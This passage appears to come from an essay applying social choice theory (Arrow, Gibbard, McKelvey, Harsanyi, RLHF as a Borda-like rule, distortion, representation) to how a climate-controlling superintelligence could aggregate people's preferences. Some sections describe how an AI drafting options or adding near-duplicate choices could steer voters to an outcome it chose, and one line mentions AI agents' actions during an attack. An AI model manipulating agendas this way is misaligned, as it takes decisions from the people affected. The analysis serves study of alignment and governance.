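The conditions conflict because together they concentrate the whole society's power in one member. Suppose a rule lets A and B get their way whenever they agree, and the three regions have the rankings in the table. A and B both prefer keep to warm, so society ranks keep above warm. If society also ranks cool above warm, A gets its way against both other regions, since only A prefers cool to warm. Otherwise, warm ranks at least as high as cool, so keep, which ranks above warm, must also rank above cool. B then gets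 its way against both other regions, since only B prefers keep to cool.

So one region has beaten the other two on some pair of options. By independence, that region must win again whenever the three divide the same way on that pair, wherever they rank the third option. Its power also extends to other pairs. Suppose B can get keep ranked above cool when A and C both disagree. Let B rank the options keep, cool, warm, while A and C both put cool first and order the other two however they like. Society ranks keep above cool because of B, and cool above warm because everyone agrees. It must therefore rank keep above warm, whatever A and C think of those two. A few more steps of this kind show that B has power over every pair.

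The same reasoning works for millions of people. When they all agree, they get their way as a group. If we divide that group in two, we can show that one of the parts also gets its way. We can then divide that part, and keep going until only one person is left, who is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

### What Arrow did not prove

The theorem shows only that every rule fails for some set of rankings. With three regions and three climates, majority voting produces a clear ranking in 204 of the 216 possible cases. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he concluded that democracy, if it means government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion. Democracy also doesn't depend on a single popular will that a vote can discover. If a vote is legitimate because it treats people as equals, it can still do that when their wishes form a cycle, although the losers may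 fairly ask who chose the order of the votes.

Arrow called his conditions value judgments, and a society can give one up, though some ways of doing so are worse than others. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that slightly relaxing the demand for a consistent ranking, by allowing inconsistent ties, leaves only rules with a group of "oligarchs" who get their way when they agree and can each block what they dislike. Even the unanimity condition has critics, including the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that it can conflict with leaving people free to decide private matters.

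Most specialists would weaken the independence condition, according to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the political theorist Gerry Mackie's argument about the US presidential election of 2000. Independence requires society's ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, as an "irrelevant" alternative, even though he was on the ballot and so was relevant in the ordinary sense.

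Giving up independence makes many voting rules available, but they can produce different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options where three well-known rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. There are respectable arguments for each rule. If an AI's designers picked the rule after seeing the ballots, they would also be picking the winner, so a community needs to settle on a rule before anyone knows whom it will favour.

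### Voting against your own first choice

A rule also has to work when voters misrepresent their preferences. Suppose the three regions vote first on cool against keep, then on the winner against warm. If all of them vote honestly, cool wins the first vote and warm wins the second, which is the worst result for A. But if A votes for keep in the first round, even though it prefers cool, keep wins that round and then beats warm, so A gets its second choice instead of its third.

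When critics pointed out that voters could manipulate Borda's rule, Borda is said to have replied that he had meant it for honest people. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that any voting rule that leaves nothing to chance and can produce at least three different outcomes either has a dictator, whose preferences alone decide the outcome, or sometimes lets someone do better by misreporting their preferences. The economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently, and it is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

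Adding chance to a voting rule can remove the incentive to lie, but the result is unattractive. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) shows that if a rule never rewards dishonesty and never picks an option when everyone prefers another, it amounts to choosing a dictator by lottery. Everyone could then safely tell the truth, but one randomly chosen person would set the climate for all of them.

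The theorem shows that manipulation is sometimes possible, but not that it is common. A single voter among millions rarely changes the result, and voters need a good idea of how others will vote to benefit from lying. Large groups that act together have a better chance, and an AI that could predict everyone's vote could tell them when lying would help.

An AI would not avoid the problem by replacing ballots with preferences inferred from behaviour, such as how much people spend on heating or which crops they plant. Gibbard derived the voting theorem from a broader one that covers any procedure in which the outcome depends on what people choose to do. Apart from trivial cases, no such procedure can guarantee everyone a course of action that is best for them whatever the others do. If an AI set the temperature according to heating bills, for example, residents who wanted a warmer climate could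 raise their bills by turning up the heating and opening the windows. Most people wouldn't bother because this costs money, but the rich could afford to do it more than the poor.

Giving each resident an AI assistant to vote on their behalf wouldn't help either. Residents could tell their assistants their true preferences, but an assistant that served its resident well would sometimes have to misreport those preferences when it voted.

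A superintelligence could avoid giving people an incentive to mislead it only if it learned their preferences from evidence they couldn't influence. That would require something close to mind reading, and residents would have to trust readings they couldn't check. Even then, the incentive to mislead might become an incentive to indoctrinate. A government that wanted a colder climate could teach its schoolchildren to want one, and the AI would correctly read the preference they had been taught.

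### When one person writes the agenda

Climates differ in more than temperature, and majority voting may not produce a consistent choice when options differ in several ways. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied voters who each have an ideal point in two or more dimensions and prefer options closer to it. Unless the ideal points balance around a centre, no option beats all the others. McKelvey proved that a chain of majority votes can then lead from any option to any other, however bad, so whoever sets the agenda can usually get almost any outcome.

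Three regions are enough to show how this works. Suppose A now wants no change, B wants 1°C of warming with no extra rain, and C wants 10% more rain at today's temperature. Each region cares as much about a tenth of a degree as about 1% of rainfall, so the table counts either one as one unit of distance. The regions vote on each new proposal against the last winner.

| Vote | Winning proposal | Distance from A's ideal | From B's ideal | From C's ideal | Who votes for it |
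|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3°C warmer, 3% wetter | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | |
| 1 | 0.6°C warmer, 6% wetter | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | B and C |
| 2 | 0.6°C warmer, 5% drier | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | A and B |
| 3 | 0.5°C cooler, 5% drier | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | A and C |
| 4 | 1.4°C warmer, 14% wetter | 19.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 | B and C |

After four honest votes, each won by a majority, all three regions are much worse off than at the start. More votes could move the outcome even further from where it began.

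A human chairman would struggle to plan this, because he would need to know everyone's preferences in detail. A superintelligence might know them very well. If it drafted the options, it could lead the regions to a climate it had chosen without lying or stopping anyone from voting.

The AI could also influence the result by adding options that hardly differ from existing ones. Suppose the first three regions use the Borda count in its usual form, where an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second. Cool, keep and warm tie with three points each. Now the AI adds a fourth option, a setting very slightly different from warm, and every region ranks it just below warm. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, warm gets six points, keep five, cool four and the new option three. Warm wins, though no region has changed how it ranks the original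 three options. Halpern and colleagues point out that this weakness matters especially for language models, which can produce any number of paraphrases of one answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar answers must be to count as near neighbours.

McKelvey's voters compare only the two options in front of them. If B and C had foreseen all four votes, they could have rejected the first step. A final vote between the winning proposal and the status quo would also help. If the starting climate was the status quo, it would beat the last proposal in the table by three votes to none. But the drafter could still choose any climate that some pair of regions prefers to the status quo, and so choose which region loses. Voters would be safer if they could also propose options themselves.

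### When everyone agrees what the scale is

A voting rule can avoid the problem in Arrow's theorem if it doesn't have to handle every possible set of rankings. People often disagree about how much of something they want but agree on what "more" and "less" mean. Their preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite point on a common scale and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people with single-peaked preferences never produces a cycle. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other.

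Suppose five towns want the temperature to change by −1.0, −0.4, +0.2, +0.5 and +3.0 degrees. The median, +0.2, beats any other proposal by at least three votes to two, because the first three towns prefer it to anything warmer and the last three prefer it to anything cooler.

The median also gives the towns no reason to lie. If the AI used the average, it would warm the climate by 0.46 degrees, and the fifth town could raise that to 1.86 by claiming to want +10. The same lie leaves the median at +0.2. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, which assumes that people might have any preferences at all. Bachmann and colleagues suggest median-based methods for setting numerical thresholds that an AI must meet before anyone may use it, partly because extreme answers have little effect.

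The first three regions couldn't have used the median, because their preferences aren't single-peaked. When preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle of three options last. But A ranks warm last, B ranks cool last and C ranks keep last, so whichever option goes in the middle, one region likes it least. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, draws the same conclusion about Condorcet's cycle in general. On a scale from cool to warm, only region C ranks the middle option last, and it has a good reason for doing so.

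Some political scientists hope that discussion can bring people closer to agreeing on a scale, even if they still want different points on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some evidence that this happens. Discussion might help the regions if it led them to see the question as one of temperature alone, but it could also persuade C to stop talking about ice storms.

The median is much less appealing when there are two scales. If the regions in McKelvey's example voted on temperature and rainfall separately, the median on both would be no change. That is A's ideal climate, but B and C would both prefer one that was 0.4°C warmer and 4% wetter. The median also doesn't account for how much people care. The town that wants +3.0 degrees might be facing ruin, while the others might hardly notice the difference.

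### Adding up how much people care

The other way out is to use more information than rankings contain. Arrow recognised late in life that letting voters call an option "good" or "bad", rather than just rank it, changes the nature of voting. But these grades help only if people mean roughly the same thing by them.

The economist John Harsanyi went further and used a measure of how strongly people want things. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how AI researchers have used the theorem he published in 1955. It makes four assumptions:

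1. Each person's choices between gambles are consistent enough for numbers, called utilities, to represent them, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.
2. The AI's choices are consistent in the same way.
3. If everyone prefers one gamble to another, so does the AI.
4. Everyone has the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

It follows that the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, *U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ, with weights that stay the same whatever the outcome. Roughly, the third assumption makes the AI's utility for a gamble depend on people's utilities for it. If the AI flips a coin to choose between two climates, each person's utility for the gamble is halfway between their utilities for the two climates, and the AI's utility for the gamble must also be halfway between its utilities for the two. Only a weighted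 sum meets this condition for every gamble.

A sum can't go round in circles, so it breaks the cycle. Suppose each of the first three regions scores its favourite climate 10 and its least favourite 0:

| | Cool | Keep | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Region B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Region C | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **13** | **16** | **15** |

With equal weights, the AI keeps the present climate. But if C had scored the options from 0 to 20, its numbers would describe the same choices, and the totals would be 16, 16 and 25, so Warm would win. Harsanyi's theorem proves that there must be weights, but not what they should be. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who had the same chance of being anybody would want the highest average. But equal weights are meaningful only if the regions' scales match.

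Arrow thought that it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, which is hard to believe as a general rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who finds a mask inconvenient and someone else who would become severely ill if the first person didn't wear one. Hardly anyone would call those losses incomparable. It is harder to say whether an ice storm in region C matters more than a ruined harvest in region B. The scale from 0 to 10 puts every region's best and worst climates equally far apart, even if one region risks deaths and another only a dull summer. Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels isn't enough to avoid impossibility results like Arrow's. Someone also has to compare the strength of different people's feelings, which raises the same difficulties as measuring stakes did for weighted votes.

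The usual training data for AI don't show how strongly people feel. If half of a population prefers cool to warm and the other half prefers the reverse, they might all be nearly indifferent, or they might be two camps who dread each other's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but that two are enough under certain conditions. The time someone takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. A superintelligence could collect far better evidence, but it would still need a judgment about how much one person's suffering counts against another's, and people could reasonably want to make that judgment themselves.

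### When people expect different futures

Harsanyi's fourth assumption, that people share the same beliefs about facts, often fails. In 2017 the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell worked out what happens without it. Suppose an AI serves several people with different beliefs and must choose a plan that they wouldn't all give up for another, each judging by their own beliefs. The AI then can't give each person's preferences a fixed weight, and must give more weight over time to the people whose beliefs predicted events better.

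Suppose region A puts the chance of a dry decade at 80% and region B puts it at 20%. They want different climates, and the AI starts by giving them equal weight. It could toss a coin to decide whose climate to provide, giving each a 50% chance. Or it could offer a deal in which A gets its way if the decade is dry and B gets its way if it isn't. Under the deal, each region thinks it has an 80% chance of getting its way, so both prefer it to the coin toss, and an AI that respects unanimity has to choose it.

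More generally, the AI multiplies each region's starting weight by the probability that region gave to what happened. After a dry decade, A's weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so A counts four times as much. If the same thing happens again, A counts sixteen times as much. An AI that started by weighting the regions equally would end up mostly serving one of them.

Both sides wanted this bargain, but only because they disagreed about the facts, and their forecasts can't both have been good. B's children would also lose influence over their climate because their parents had misjudged the rain. That is a strong reason to doubt that an AI should act on every unanimous preference. The AI could instead keep the weights fixed and use the same forecasts for everyone, though people would then have to agree on whose forecasts to use.

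### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI shouldn't aim to satisfy humanity's combined preferences, however well it combines them. In their view, people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and adjust them to their circumstances, which may be oppressive. If people in a valley that has flooded for generations stop hoping for anything better, an AI that counts their preferences will find little demand for flood defences.

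What people say they want also depends on the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy an AI that writes out copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but that doesn't mean they think the AI should do it, all things considered. Adding up ratings can also mislead. If most of the people who rate an AI's answers don't notice a certain kind of insult, their combined ratings will teach the AI that the insult is harmless. It might be better to give more weight to the people it hurts, partly because they know more about the harm.

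They also have practical objections. Planning for everybody's preferences at once may be too complex to compute, and they doubt that any developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial planner would have an incentive to do so. A planner with that much power would be more likely to serve its creators. They recommend many AI systems, each following standards that stakeholders have negotiated for its role, as drivers follow the rules of the road. Agreeing on such standards should be much easier than agreeing on a ranking of every possible outcome.

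This is persuasive for assistants, cars and most other uses of AI, where one person's system can differ from another's, but less so for a shared environment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement becomes more dangerous when an AI imposes serious costs on outsiders, and the weather AI can hardly avoid imposing such costs. They suggest that where people fail to agree, an AI could follow standards people *would* agree to. But, as Simmons objected to Kant, the fact that people would agree to something doesn't mean they have agreed to it.

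Negotiated standards also don't fully avoid the problems the theorems describe. If the regions must choose among three standards, their rankings can form a cycle, just as their rankings of the climates did. Still, a limit set in advance, such as the ban on leaving a community without drinking water, would reduce the damage that a cycle, a dishonest vote or a manipulated agenda can do.

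## Which decision rule suits an environment that everyone shares?

No voting rule works well for every set of preferences, but people who share a climate still have to use some rule. The choice matters because rules that all sound fair can produce different weather from the same preferences.

### Three plans for the rain

Suppose 100 people share a region whose weather AI has three options. Plan P brings a lot more rain, plan Q brings a little more, and R is the status quo, which continues if the region adopts neither plan. The 51 farmers on the plain want as much rain as they can get. The 34 people in the coastal city would like slightly fuller reservoirs, but a lot more rain would flood their streets. The 15 people in the valley would have damp cellars under Q and would lose their homes under P.

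The table shows what each plan is worth to each person on a scale from 0 to 10, assuming a unit means the same for everyone.

| Group | Plan P | Plan Q | Status quo R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 farmers | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 34 city residents | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 15 valley residents | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Seven familiar rules give these results:

| Rule | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | P beats Q and R, each by 51 to 49 | P |
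| Highest total value | P 646, Q 655, R 500 | Q |
| Borda count | P 102, Q 134, R 64 | Q |
| Two-thirds majority against the status quo | 51 people support P and 85 support Q | Q |
| Unanimity | 49 people reject P and 15 reject Q | R |
| Best result for the worst-off | Lowest value is 0 under P, 4 under Q, 5 under R | R |
| One random voter's choice | A lottery | P 51%, Q 34%, R 15% |

Anyone who knew these preferences and could choose the rule could therefore have any of the three plans.

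### Counting heads or adding up gains

Majority vote is easy to check, and it is a strong candidate when there are only two options. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, in this case, it is the only rule that always gives an answer (which may be a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie.

Majority rule ignores how much people care. If the region chooses P over Q, the 51 farmers gain 3 units each, or 153 in total, while the other 49 people lose a total of 162. The same 51 people could also win every year, and the other 49 can't leave.

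The rule of the highest total, which utilitarians favour, does count the size of each gain and loss, but it gives people's homes no protection beyond that. Q wins by only 9 units. If the farmers valued it at 6.8 instead of 7, its total would drop to about 645 and P would win, so a small error in measuring how farmers feel about drizzle could make 15 people lose their homes.

The Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, picks Q because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours broadly acceptable options, and that critics object to it for choosing bland options over ones that some people love and others hate. The objection is fair when people are choosing films, but blandness is often an advantage when they are choosing a climate, because nobody can escape it.

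The rule's sensitivity to the list of options is a more serious problem. Without R on the ballot, P would beat Q by 51 to 49. If the ballot also included a slightly worse copy of P, which everyone ranked just below the original, P would beat Q by 202 points to 183. The farmers could also cheat by ranking Q last. If 33 to 37 of them did, P would win. If all 51 did, R would win, the worst result for them.

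### Protecting the people who would lose

A two-thirds rule blocks P and passes Q. It requires a bare majority to seek wider support, which is sensible when a decision affects everyone. But the valley's 15 votes can't block anything without help from the city, so Q passes over the valley's objections. The rule also provides no way to choose between two plans that both get two-thirds against the status quo.

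Unanimity protects everyone from ending up worse off than they are now, but it also preserves the status quo, however bad it is. Keeping R spares 15 people a loss of 1 unit each and denies 85 people a gain of 2 units each, so the region gives up 170 units of gain to avoid 15 units of loss.

Helping the worst-off also leads to R, but for a different reason. This rule is often associated with Rawls, although he meant his version only for the basic institutions of society. It protects people because they have little, whereas unanimity protects anyone who would lose, including the rich. If a drought had reduced the farmers to 2 units under R, the worst-off rule would lead to Q, because the lowest value under Q is 4. Unanimity would still keep R, since the valley would object to Q. A problem with the worst-off rule is that even a tiny gain for the worst-off outweighs any loss to everybody else.

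A less extreme rule sets a floor and chooses the highest total among the options that leave nobody below it. The region would choose Q with a floor of 4, but would have to keep R with a floor of 5. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study such rules and prove that, in their model, a floor works like extra weight in the total, but only for people who would otherwise fall below it. The valley would therefore have extra influence when its homes were at stake, but not over ordinary drizzle.

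They also tried such floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Without a floor, the highest-total rule left some people worse off than if the AI had picked answers at random. Floors prevented this but lowered the average, because a small number of people had floors that were hard to meet. A region would face the same trade-off, so it should probably reserve floors for severe losses.

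Letting a randomly chosen voter decide gives nobody a reason to lie, and it lets minorities win sometimes. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case this rule can lose almost all the benefit that another rule would have produced. The worst case arises when a few people care intensely and a large majority leans slightly the other way. The loss was limited in the data they examined on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

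In the region, the lottery would give an average total of about 627, less than either P or Q. A lottery is also riskier for a climate than for a chatbot, where each answer can come from a new draw. A household that loses its home in one draw can't get it back in the next. If one in a hundred residents wanted something catastrophic, a yearly draw would more likely than not choose one of them within 69 years.

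### Paying the valley to agree

The region could also change the options. Suppose the farmers and city residents each give up half a unit, 42.5 units in total, to compensate the valley for its damp cellars. Of this total, 30 units reach the valley and the rest goes on administration. Compensated Q is then worth 6.5 to each farmer and city resident, and 6 to each valley resident.

Everyone prefers Q with this compensation to the status quo, so it would pass even under unanimity. It is also the best option for the worst-off. But its total is only 642.5, so the highest-total rule would still choose Q without compensation, which totals 655. Giving up 12.5 units across the region to get everybody's agreement seems reasonable for a decision that nobody can opt out of. And because the valley could refuse the offer, its acceptance would be real consent.

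Someone still has to decide how much to pay. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems like this one. Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets without a deal. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over their fallbacks. Here the fallback is R, and the gains from compensated Q are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Q without compensation isn't an acceptable deal because it would leave the valley worse off than R.

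Multiplying the gains favours deals that benefit everybody. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but for one person from each half the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3. Unlike adding utilities, multiplying them doesn't require people's scales to match. If a valley resident doubled all her numbers, the product for every deal would double, and the best deal would stay the same.

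In this example, Nash's solution is very close to the half-unit payment. If each of the 85 people pays *t*, each valley resident receives 4*t*. The product of all 100 gains is then (2 − *t*)⁸⁵ × (4*t* − 1)¹⁵, which is largest when *t* is about 0.51.

The answer depends on who counts as a party, though. If the valley bargained as one bloc and everyone else as another, the product would be (2 − *t*) × (4*t* − 1), which is largest when the payment is 1.125. Each valley resident would then get 8.5 units and each person outside it 5.875. Bargaining between countries raises the same problem, because a country of one million people and a country of one billion may each count as one party.

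Fallbacks matter even more. Suppose a drought made the status quo worth only 3 to the valley while everyone else stayed at 5. With 100 separate bargainers, the payment would drop from 0.51 to about 0.09, and each valley resident would get 4.35 units instead of 6.05. People in a desperate position get a worse deal because walking away would leave them worse off. If the AI's owner could threaten the valley with a drought, the owner would gain from the threat alone, so a fair bargain needs a fallback that no party can manipulate.

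Requiring unanimous agreement also gives people a reason to hold out for more. Compensated Q is worth 141.5 units more than R to the other 99 people, and a single valley resident could demand most of that for her signature. The region could prevent this by using a public formula to set the payment and requiring broad agreement instead of unanimity.

### How large a majority?

Little in the two-thirds rule itself explains why the threshold shouldn't be 60% or 90%. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Weitzman (2015) derived a threshold from how much harm people suffer when a change goes too far.

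Weitzman's example is a sunshade of reflective particles that aircraft would release into the stratosphere. It would block about 1% of sunlight and cool the planet quickly, much as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo lowered temperatures by about half a degree for a year or two. It might cost around $8 billion a year, which many countries could afford on their own.

Efforts to cut greenhouse gases suffer from free riders, who leave the expense to others. The sunshade has the opposite problem, which Weitzman calls the free driver problem. The country that wants the most cooling can impose it on all the others, who would find it hard to undo. A company whose superintelligence could set the weather would be in a similar position.

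To derive the threshold, suppose everyone has a preferred amount of cooling. Each step beyond it harms a person by *a* units, and each step short of it harms them by *b* units. Now consider one more step of cooling, and let *s* be the share of people who still want more. Each of them gains *b*, and each of the others loses *a*. The step does more good than harm if

*s* × *b* > (1 − *s*) × *a*,

which is the same as

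*s* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If too much cooling is three times as harmful as too little, the required share is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. If too much is twice as harmful, it is two-thirds, and if both are equally harmful, it is 50%, an ordinary majority. Unanimity would be right only if too little cooling did no harm.

Suppose five countries of equal size want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. For each tenth of a degree, count 3 units of harm to a country that gets too much and 1 unit to a country that gets too little. If there is no cooling at the start, the rules lead to these results:

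| Who decides | Cooling | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| The country that wants the most | 1.5 degrees | 144 |
| A simple majority | 0.4 degrees | 31 |
| 75% to increase, 25% to reduce | 0.2 degrees | 25 |
| Any country can veto | None | 27 |

In this case, even a complete ban would do far less harm than letting the keenest country decide.

Unlike an ordinary supermajority, Weitzman's rule makes cooling hard to increase but easy to reduce. By the same calculation, a quarter of the people should be enough to reduce it. If one country had already cooled the planet by 0.4 degrees, the two countries that wanted less could bring it back to 0.2. A rule that required 75% for every change would leave it at 0.4 and reward whoever had acted first. The thresholds reverse when too little does more harm than too much. If too few flood defences are three times as harmful as too many, a quarter of the people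 should be able to demand more.

The derivation assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for everyone, which Weitzman admits is a very strong assumption. If each extra step threatened a few people with ruin while the rest hardly noticed it, the threshold would be too low. He also calls his choice of 75% somewhat arbitrary, and suggests 80% for more cautious people and two-thirds for less cautious ones. He thinks countries would ideally settle the number at a convention before they knew how it would affect them. He has no good answer to why countries would agree to obey such a vote.

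Even so, this is a better reason for a threshold than tradition is. Under a 75% rule, the region's 100 people could move from R to Q, which 85 of them support, but not from Q to P, which only 51 support. A floor would protect the valley's homes whatever the vote, and compensation could win the valley's agreement to Q. For a shared environment, combining a threshold, a floor and compensation seems better than using any of the seven rules alone. The combination allows changes that most people want and makes it hardest to adopt those that would ruin somebody.

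### The rule inside an AI's training

Developers who train an AI on people's comparisons of answers are already using a decision rule. In the usual method, that rule is close to a Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for the case where the program isn't told who made each comparison, assuming that data is unlimited and every pair is compared equally often.

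If the 100 residents trained their weather AI in this way, 51% would choose P over Q, 51% would choose P over R, and 85% would choose Q over R. The program has to give each plan a single score and predicts people's choices from the differences between scores. No three scores can match all three percentages. The first two percentages suggest that P is about as popular as Q and about as popular as R, so Q and R should be about equally popular, but 85% prefer Q to R.

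The program's best compromise is a score of about 0.45 for Q, 0 for P and −0.54 for R. These scores predict that 61% of people would choose Q over P, but only 49% do. An AI that picks the option with the highest score would choose Q, even though a majority prefers P.

In this region, that also gives the highest total, but it doesn't have to. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for the richer students, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

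A small change in how developers prepare the data, which an engineer might think of as removing noise, can reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues report that many well-known systems replace divided judgments with the majority's answer before training. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. P wins two contests, Q one and R none, so the AI would choose P and flood the valley.

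Researchers disagree about how well standard training respects majorities. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that it respects them under mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), their result assumes that only one evaluator judges each comparison, so the data contains no divided votes. The training isn't neutral in either case, because every method of learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out.

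### What comparisons can't tell an AI

A better decision rule can't recover information that people never gave. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much people can lose when an AI learns only from comparisons. They divide the best average value people could have had by the average value people get from the trained AI, and call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people might get only half of what was possible.

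In their model, people sometimes choose the option they like less by mistake, but less often when the difference matters more to them. A number called β measures how reliably they choose the option they prefer. Suppose options are valued on a scale from 0 to 1 and β is 5. Someone choosing between options worth 0 and 1 then picks the better one 99% of the time, but only 73% of the time if the options are worth 0.4 and 0.6.

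These mistakes can help, because people tend to make fewer of them when they care more. If the 100 residents chose in this way, with their values divided by ten, P would win 49.7% of its comparisons with Q, because the farmers would make slightly more mistakes than the valley residents, who have more to lose. If β were 10, people would make fewer mistakes and P would win 50.5%.

But mistakes don't reveal enough. Suppose that about 5% of people need one particular flood defence, which they value at 1, and have no use for any alternative. The other 95% value that defence at 0 and each alternative at 0.02. When β is 5, the two groups' choices almost exactly cancel out, so every comparison looks like a coin toss. The comparisons wouldn't distinguish the defence, even though its average value is about 2.5 times that of any alternative.

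Gölz and colleagues turn this example into a general limit. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.53 when β is 5. For standard training, they prove only that the distortion is at most the square of this number, or about 6.4, and when β is large it can be at least twice the minimum. Developers usually also limit how far training may move an AI from its earlier behaviour. The distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with β.

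Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It selects a lottery over options that no other lottery would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, rather than scoring each option. For three regions whose preferences form a perfect cycle, it would give each climate a one-in-three chance. If the 100 residents made no mistakes, it would choose P, which beats both alternatives. P's total is lower than Q's, so a method with the best worst-case guarantee can still do slightly worse in a particular case.

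*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply to this work, is more favorable to standard training. Its results depend on how closely the answers that people compare resemble those the AI would have given before this training. If they match, standard training can do nearly as well on average as the best possible model, and the loss from a mismatch is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. That is reassuring for chatbots, but a superintelligence might propose climates unlike any that people had compared.

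Some of the most promising new methods avoid the conflict by giving people different answers. This isn't possible in a shared environment, where the plain and the valley must both live with the same decision about rain. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, illustrate the benefit of separate answers with two equally large groups who each value only their favourite of two answers. Any single answer, or lottery between the two, gives an average value of 0.5, while giving each group its favourite raises the average to 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, their method reduced the distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08.

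### Why a voting rule in training is not a mandate

Suppose a company trains its weather AI with an excellent decision rule, and the AI chooses plan Q. Q may be a good plan, and the company's data came from the residents. But the company still governs the region if it alone decided whose preferences to collect, which options to compare and how to count the answers.

Standard training, like an opinion poll, gives people very little of what makes a vote binding. Someone who is paid to compare two chatbot answers may not know that her choice will affect strangers. She doesn't know which rule will combine her choice with other people's, and she can't campaign for her view or demand a recount. The company can change the rule before the next version without telling her. Voters can look up how their electoral system works, even if most couldn't explain the mathematics, and they can elect legislators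 who promise to change it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods concentrate power in whoever sets the weights and floors. They point out that standard training already sets such weights implicitly, through the choice of who gives feedback. Their mathematics shows the consequences of different weights and floors so that people can debate them, but they do not say who should set them.

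A region could use the same tools in a legitimate procedure, with the AI still doing the counting. It could choose the rule in public before anyone knew which plan would win, publish the results, let residents challenge them, and vote again after a few years.

The region would also need a better way to choose whom to ask. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have often recruited evaluators through online job platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They suggest selecting a representative group instead, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies, or letting stakeholders elect people to give feedback for them.

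## Can a small group of representatives decide for billions of people?

Eight billion people can't decide together everything that a superintelligence does. If each person spent one minute on a single question, that would add up to about 15,000 years of human time, and most people would have learned almost nothing about the question before answering. Large societies therefore let a few people decide for the rest.

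### Too many questions for everyone

The number of questions is as big a problem as the number of people. During the weekend of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions. One person spending a minute on each would have needed 283 hours to review them, far more than the 48 in a weekend. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, starts from the same difficulty in *AI Governance*: AI affects everybody, but nobody can take part in every decision. It concludes that people should take turns, with a lottery deciding whose turn it is.

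Representatives also have more reason than ordinary voters to study a question. One voter among a hundred million almost never changes the result, so she has little reason to spend a month learning about rainfall. A member of a body of 151 has about a 6.5% chance of casting the deciding vote, if each of the other members is equally likely to vote either way.

In return for giving up the decision, everyone else could reasonably want representatives who answer to them, understand the question and resemble them.

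### Politicians, lotteries, experts and machines

It is hard to find representatives who do well on all three counts:

| Representatives | Accountability | Competence | Resemblance to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected legislature | Voters can remove them | Advisers and committees, but few members know much about AI | Usually older, richer and better educated |
| Citizens' assembly | Members answer to nobody once they go home | Weeks of study, but little specialist knowledge | Close, if the people invited agree to come |
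| Expert delegates | Depends on who appoints them | High on technical facts, ordinary on values | Low |
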